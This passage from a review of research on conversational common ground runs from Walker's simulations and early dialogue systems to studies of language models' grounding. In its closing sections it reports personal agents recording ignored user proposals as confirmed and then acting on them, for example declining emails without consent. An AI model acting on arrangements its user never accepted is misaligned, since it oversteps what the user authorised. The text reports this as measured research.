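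The experiments also provide little evidence about difficult inferences. The agents always infer that they no longer have a rug they have used, so stating it can only stop them from forgetting it. In separate experiments, reported in a technical paper with the same title as her thesis, Walker limited the agents' ability to draw conclusions. These agents did as well as agents with perfect inference when their partners stated the conclusions.

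A more recent study with people suggests that redundancy has a drawback that Design-World leaves out. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, asked how readers interpret "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Shoppers normally pay, so the second sentence seems to add nothing. A reader might ignore this or conclude that paying is unusual for John.

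In the first of their three experiments, 700 people read short stories in which one character says something like this to another, then used a slider to rate how often John usually pays. Other readers rated John without reading the sentence about the cashier, as a baseline. To check that any effect came from the redundancy and not the wording, some versions mentioned something shoppers don't always do, such as getting apples, and others first explained that John was usually broke and often didn't pay.

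Readers who saw the redundant sentence tended to conclude that John doesn't usually pay. They often drew this inference when the sentence ended in an exclamation mark or began "Oh yeah, and", but did so far less often when it ended in a full stop. So readers seem to draw the inference mainly when the speaker appears to be emphasizing the redundant information.

Stalnaker's theory of assertion predicts this reaction when somebody seems to state the obvious. Rules against redundancy therefore affect how people interpret each other, even though speakers on the radio break them in one utterance out of eight.

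The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of redundancy. Kravtchenko and Demberg excluded cases where the speaker repeats something already said, and used facts that readers would supply from general knowledge. Their readers also had no decision to make, so John's payment couldn't serve as a reason for anything. A closer test of Walker's theory would present the same known fact both on its own and in support of a proposal. If she is right, people should look for a hidden meaning mainly when the fact stands alone.

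For a Design-World agent, the only drawback of hearing a known fact is the effort and memory it takes. A person may also wonder why the speaker mentioned it. If Ann says, "The lift's broken, remember, so we'll need the stairs," Ben will understand that she is giving the reason they need the stairs. If she just announces "The lift's broken!" when they have both known it for a week, he may well think that somebody repaired it and it has broken again.

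## Can computer systems keep a common ground with people?

Walker's agents talked only to each other, in an artificial language. In the same years, other researchers were building programs that conversed with people, and they had to decide what a program should store about its agreements with the user.

### Programs with an explicit record

David Traum and his colleagues at the University of Rochester built TRAINS-93, an assistant that helped its user plan how to move freight by rail. Traum's *Conversational Agency* describes the part of the program that managed the conversation. It stored its own beliefs and also kept each possible step of the plan in one of four places.

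| Where the step is | What that means |
|---|---|
| Private | The program has worked the step out but hasn't mentioned it. |
| Proposed | The user or the program has suggested it, and the other hasn't acknowledged it. |
| Proposed and acknowledged | They mutually believe that one of them has suggested it. |
| Shared | They have both accepted it and intend to carry it out. |

An acknowledgement moves a step from the second row to the third, and an acceptance moves it to the fourth. In Traum's example, the user says, "There are oranges at Corning." The program takes this as both information and a suggestion to use those oranges, and enters both as unacknowledged. It is still the user's turn, so the program waits. The user then asks, "Is a boxcar there?" The question obliges the program to answer, so it checks its beliefs, finds no boxcar at Corning and says, "No there isn't." The reply also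 acknowledges the remark about the oranges, so the suggestion to use them moves to the third row, though the program hasn't accepted it yet.

The program also used the record to choose what to do next. Once it had met its obligations and dealt with anything unacknowledged, it turned to the open proposals. It accepted the user's proposals unless they had a fault or it had found a better one. If the user had acknowledged one of the program's proposals but not accepted it, the program asked the user to do so.

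A later program, which gave driving directions, recorded public commitments instead of beliefs, much as Geurts recommends. *Modelling Grounding and Discourse Obligations Using Update Rules*, by Matheson, Poesio and Traum, gives its rule for assertions, under which the speaker becomes committed to the proposition, and the hearer does too if the hearer accepts it. The program also rated its confidence that it had understood the caller. When a caller gave the starting point as "Malvern" and the rating was low, the program recorded no commitment and asked, "Great Malvern?" It recorded that both of them were committed to Great Malvern as the starting point only after the caller said "Yes."

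They built this program with a toolkit that Larsson and Traum designed for comparing theories of dialogue and described in *Information state and dialogue management in the TRINDI Dialogue Move Engine Toolkit*. A designer specifies what information to store, how to represent it, which kinds of utterance change it, what rules govern each change and in what order to apply them. In the paper's sample theory, asking "Where do you want to go?" puts that question on a shared stack. The answer "Malvern" removes the question and adds the destination to the shared beliefs.

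Collagen, the project in which Charles Rich and Candace Sidner applied Lochbaum's model, stored a partial SharedPlan. *COLLAGEN* (Rich, Sidner and Lesh, 2000) describes agents that work alongside a user on the same screen. Each agent keeps a stack of current goals and, for each goal, a tree of steps. It uses Lochbaum's procedure to update both after every remark or action by either party. For example, when a user tells the video-recorder agent that she wants to record a programme, the agent puts that goal on the stack, displays the recording schedule, marks that step as done and treats adding a programme as her expected next step.

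The benefit is clearest when a user loses track of what they were doing. One user of a graphics tool went to lunch in the middle of a task, came back and asked, "Where are we?" The agent replied that she was defining an expression for column 1, as part of making a logic table.

These programs worked because their designers had already written down what people might do. Collagen's agents needed a recipe for every task, and the directions program used very simple routines to interpret what callers said. According to the University of Rochester's *The TRAINS Project*, the early TRAINS systems were limited in scope but important because they showed that spoken dialogue systems were possible.

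### Why a transcript isn't common ground

Language models can talk about freight, couches or video recorders without anyone writing a recipe for the task, but they usually have no table of proposals or stack of goals. They generate each message from the text of the conversation so far. Some products also save notes between conversations.

A transcript, such as one of Ann planning the move with an AI assistant, contains evidence from which someone could work out the common ground, but it doesn't contain the common ground itself.

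| What the transcript contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The assistant offers to book movers and cancel the desk. Ann types "OK". | whether she accepted both, accepted one, or had only read the message |
| Ann mentions the green couch, and the assistant replies, "Got it, the green one." | whether the assistant will take the colour into account when it matters |
| They discuss a Friday delivery and then talk about the lift for an hour. | whether Friday is still the plan |

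Mohapatra and colleagues, in *Frame of Reference* (2026), call the problem in the second row an "illusion of grounding", in which a system gives plausible acknowledgements but later fails to use the information.

A careful reader could answer many of these questions from the wording and from what Ann did next. A language model might do the same each time it reads the transcript, and if so, it wouldn't need a separate record. Researchers can test whether models do this.

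### Do language models check that they have understood?

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for charitable donations. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write a replacement based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled both versions. The table gives the percentage of messages that did each job, with the human figure first.

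| | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a follow-up question | 28 / 11 | 12 / 12 | 8 / 2 |
| Only acknowledges | 13 / 1 | 17 / 6 | 6 / 2 |
| Asks for clarification | 3 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 0.3 / 0 |

Overall, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to do any of these things. Instructing it to do better raised follow-up questions in the emotional-support conversations from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human rate.

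Shaikh and colleagues partly blame preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. Their figures for one open model, Mistral, are more mixed. After preference training, it asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages, down from 20%) but acknowledged more often (19%, up from 12%). However, it less often did the same thing as the human at the same point in the conversation.

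Omar Shaikh, the first author, and a different group of colleagues then studied real conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant, with logs of people using OpenAI's models. The figures are percentages of each party's messages.

| | Assistant is a language model | Assistant is a person |
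|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2 | 2 |
| User asks for clarification | 6 | 3 |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45 | 5 |
| User corrects the assistant or rewords a request | 23 | 7 |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that models ask for clarification a third as often as their users do, but the human assistants asked no more often than the models, which makes that comparison less telling. The bottom row gives better evidence of trouble, since users had to correct a model or rephrase a request about three times as often as they did with a person. Shaikh and colleagues note that the tasks in the collections differed, which may explain some of the gap.

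Trouble also tended to recur. In the WildChat logs, 12% of conversations showed a correction or similar sign of trouble at the start, and after one such sign the chance of another was 30%. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but a difficult request would also cause both.

The two studies seem to disagree about acknowledgements, since the first found that models produced too few and the second found too many. This is probably because they defined acknowledgement differently. The first counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, like "I see." The second also counted cases where a model repeats the instruction before carrying it out, as in "I can help you write a story". Such repetition is weak evidence that the model has understood what the user wants.

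The team also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests. A forecasting model predicted from each request whether the user would later have to clarify, correct or follow up. The tested models earned a point for each of those requests on which they took the initiative, and for each of the others that they simply answered. The models, among them GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They nearly always just answered, so they scored 96% on the requests that needed only an answer and 2% on the rest. A small Llama model scored 54% when a forecaster signaled when it should ask.

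RIFTS is an unreliable guide to what a good assistant should do. The forecaster was only a little better than guessing (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the forecaster that helped Llama was the same kind as the one that chose the requests. The approved response to one request, "What causes tailbone pain?", is a question, but many people would prefer a list of causes. By Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of least collaborative effort, a rough answer that the user corrects can take the two of them less effort than a question. The balance of effort changes with a model, because a long answer takes it little effort to write and the user a lot of effort to read.

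All of these models are now old. Newer models have been given a harder test, in which the partners have to keep understanding each other over many turns.

### Models with a partner who sees something else

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matching task with pictures of baskets. A director saw 12 baskets in a target order and described them in typed messages to a matcher, who had the same 12 and four others. Each pair did four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time. People and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filled the two roles in every combination.

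| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | person | 32 | 80% | +4 points | −75 |
| model | model | 18 | 92% | −5 points | no reliable change |
| model | person | 17 | 85% | −15 points | no reliable change |
| person | model | 22 | lowest of the four | no reliable change | no reliable change |

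The human pairs behaved like the students in the 1980s. One pair tried several descriptions of a basket and settled on "scary rodent". The model pairs used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. After placing a basket, a typical model matcher confirmed it by repeating the whole description ("tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles"), where a person would type "got it". Some people who worked with a model director began by asking it questions and then gave up.

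Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of an ability to build common ground. Its wordiness is better evidence for this than its falling accuracy. They had switched off the model's reasoning, the step in which it works through a problem before replying, so that it would answer quickly. In later rounds, the model directors sometimes described baskets in the wrong order, which is a bookkeeping error rather than a misunderstanding between partners. Pairs of models with reasoning switched on placed 92% to 100% of the baskets correctly in the fourth round, compared with 77% without it, though their messages stayed long. Each of these follow-ups had at most two runs, so they show only that the decline in accuracy may not be inevitable.

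Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% whichever model directed. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 began at 25% or 33% and ended at 8% or 63%, depending on which model directed.

Other experiments give the partners different information from the start. In the PhotoBook game, each player sees six similar photographs, and the two must chat to find out which ones they share. Zeng and colleagues report that when Saki Imai and others had pairs of models play it in 2025, the models were nearly as accurate as people but less efficient, and adapted their wording differently. So partners can succeed without short agreed names if both are willing to read a full description every time. But people dislike doing this, and those who worked with GPT-5.2 on the baskets rated it much lower for capability, helpfulness and adaptability than people rated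 each other.

In these tasks, one partner describes something and the other identifies it, or both compare pictures. The tasks test whether a model can keep track of what its partner has understood, which planning together also requires. But the partners never have to divide up work or drop a step that has become pointless.

### Keeping the record for a group

If a model doesn't keep a record of the common ground, a separate program might extract one from the conversation. Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*. They studied groups of three people who knew the weight of one of five coloured blocks and had to work out the others with a balance scale.

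Their system sorts propositions into open questions, evidence and facts. It starts with 25 open questions, because each of the five blocks could weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams. A proposition becomes evidence when somebody states it as an answer, and a fact when somebody accepts it.

| What happens | The system's record |
|---|---|
| Participant 3 puts the red and blue blocks on the scale and says they look "fairly equal". | evidence that red and blue weigh the same |
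| Participant 1 says, "yeah, I suppose." | a fact that they weigh the same |
| Participant 3 says that the two blocks weigh 10 each. | evidence that each weighs 10 |
| Participant 1 says, "wait, let's see." | still only evidence |

A neural network makes these decisions based on people's words, tone of voice, gestures and handling of the blocks, and fixed rules then update the lists. *TRACE* (2025) presents a later system that does this tracking in real time.

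Facts are supposed to be what all three people believe, but Participant 2 hasn't spoken in the example, so the rule treats one person's "I suppose" as the group's agreement. That is reasonable when the group is judging block weights but risky for a committee. People also find it hard to say when something has become shared. Two annotators who labelled the recordings for statements, acceptances and doubts agreed only moderately (0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A program that learns from these labels can hardly be more reliable than they are.

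### Does a model need a separate record?

The most direct test comes from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which concerns assistants that act for a user over several months. In its opening example, an assistant proposes to its user that it decline all future cold sales pitches without asking first. In one version the user agrees, and in another the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it without asking only if the user agreed, and otherwise ask.

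Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios of this sort, each with five versions. In four, the user accepts the assistant's proposal, ignores it, revises it or limits it to certain situations. In the fifth, the assistant makes no proposal. The resulting 800 tests are set in histories of 18 conversations. The main score is the share of scenarios in which a model both acts when the user accepted the proposal and asks when the user ignored it, so a model that always acts or always asks scores zero.

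| What the model has | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No history at all | 10% | 0% |
| The full transcript | 14% | 7% |
| Only a list of the assistant's proposals | 9% | 7% |
| The list, with each proposal correctly marked as accepted or not | 34% | 41% |
| The full transcript, with a ledger and checks | 49% | 56% |

Giving models the full transcript was barely better than giving them nothing. With it, GPT-5.4 mini scored 9% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 3%. A longer context window would not have helped, since the models already had the whole history. In 71% of their errors with the full transcript, the models had the evidence available and still acted wrongly.

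The last row adds what Chen and colleagues call a Grounding Layer. It keeps a ledger recording each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Before the assistant does anything consequential, the system checks the ledger using fixed rules and also searches the original dialogue for anything the ledger has missed. In effect, this restores the distinction TRAINS-93 made between what one party had proposed and what both had accepted.

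A ledger drawn from the transcript helps even though it adds no information, perhaps because it brings up the user's answer just when the assistant is about to act. Walker's forgetful agents likewise did better when a partner mentioned a shared fact when it was relevant to a decision.

The evidence for the ledger itself is weaker than the table suggests, because the Grounding Layer also includes the rules. Chen and colleagues compared the layer with a version that had the same rules and access to the dialogue but no ledger. With a memory system called MemOS, adding the ledger raised DeepSeek's score from 27% to 44% but made no reliable difference for Qwen. Much of the layer's benefit may come from making an assistant stop and check before it acts.

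Some evidence also supports relying on better models instead of a ledger. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek's score rose from 6% to 16% on the transcript alone and from 43% to 73% with correctly marked proposals, so reasoning helped more when the model didn't have to work out what the user had agreed to. Chen and colleagues mostly tested small, cheap models, and stronger ones may read a transcript better. Training can also change related behavior: Zeng and colleagues report that Yilun Hua and others trained models in 2025 to settle on concise expressions, which shortened their messages by up to 26%. Neither that training nor the forecaster that prompted Llama to ask questions used a record. But shorter messages and timely questions don't show that a model will remember what its user declined months earlier, and the ledger has the better results on that so far.

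An inaccurate record of a conversation can be worse than no record. Chen and colleagues also examined Hermes and OpenJarvis, two personal agents that write their own notes. When these agents kept a proposal the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. With Qwen as the underlying model, turning on memory made Hermes 14 percentage points more likely to act on an ignored proposal, and OpenJarvis 11 points more likely.

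A system that keeps a record of common ground also needs a rule for interpreting silence. In the WildChat logs, users ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41% only implicitly, for example by building on them. Chen and colleagues found that agents respond to the two cases in much the same way. Walker's agents treat moving on as acceptance, which works when both partners are choosing furniture and a bad choice loses a few points. But if an assistant following that rule offered to decline sales pitches and its user changed the subject, it would start declining them. TRAINS-93 asked again when the user had only acknowledged a proposal. This would be tedious for every furniture choice, but it is a sensible precaution before sending emails in someone else's name.
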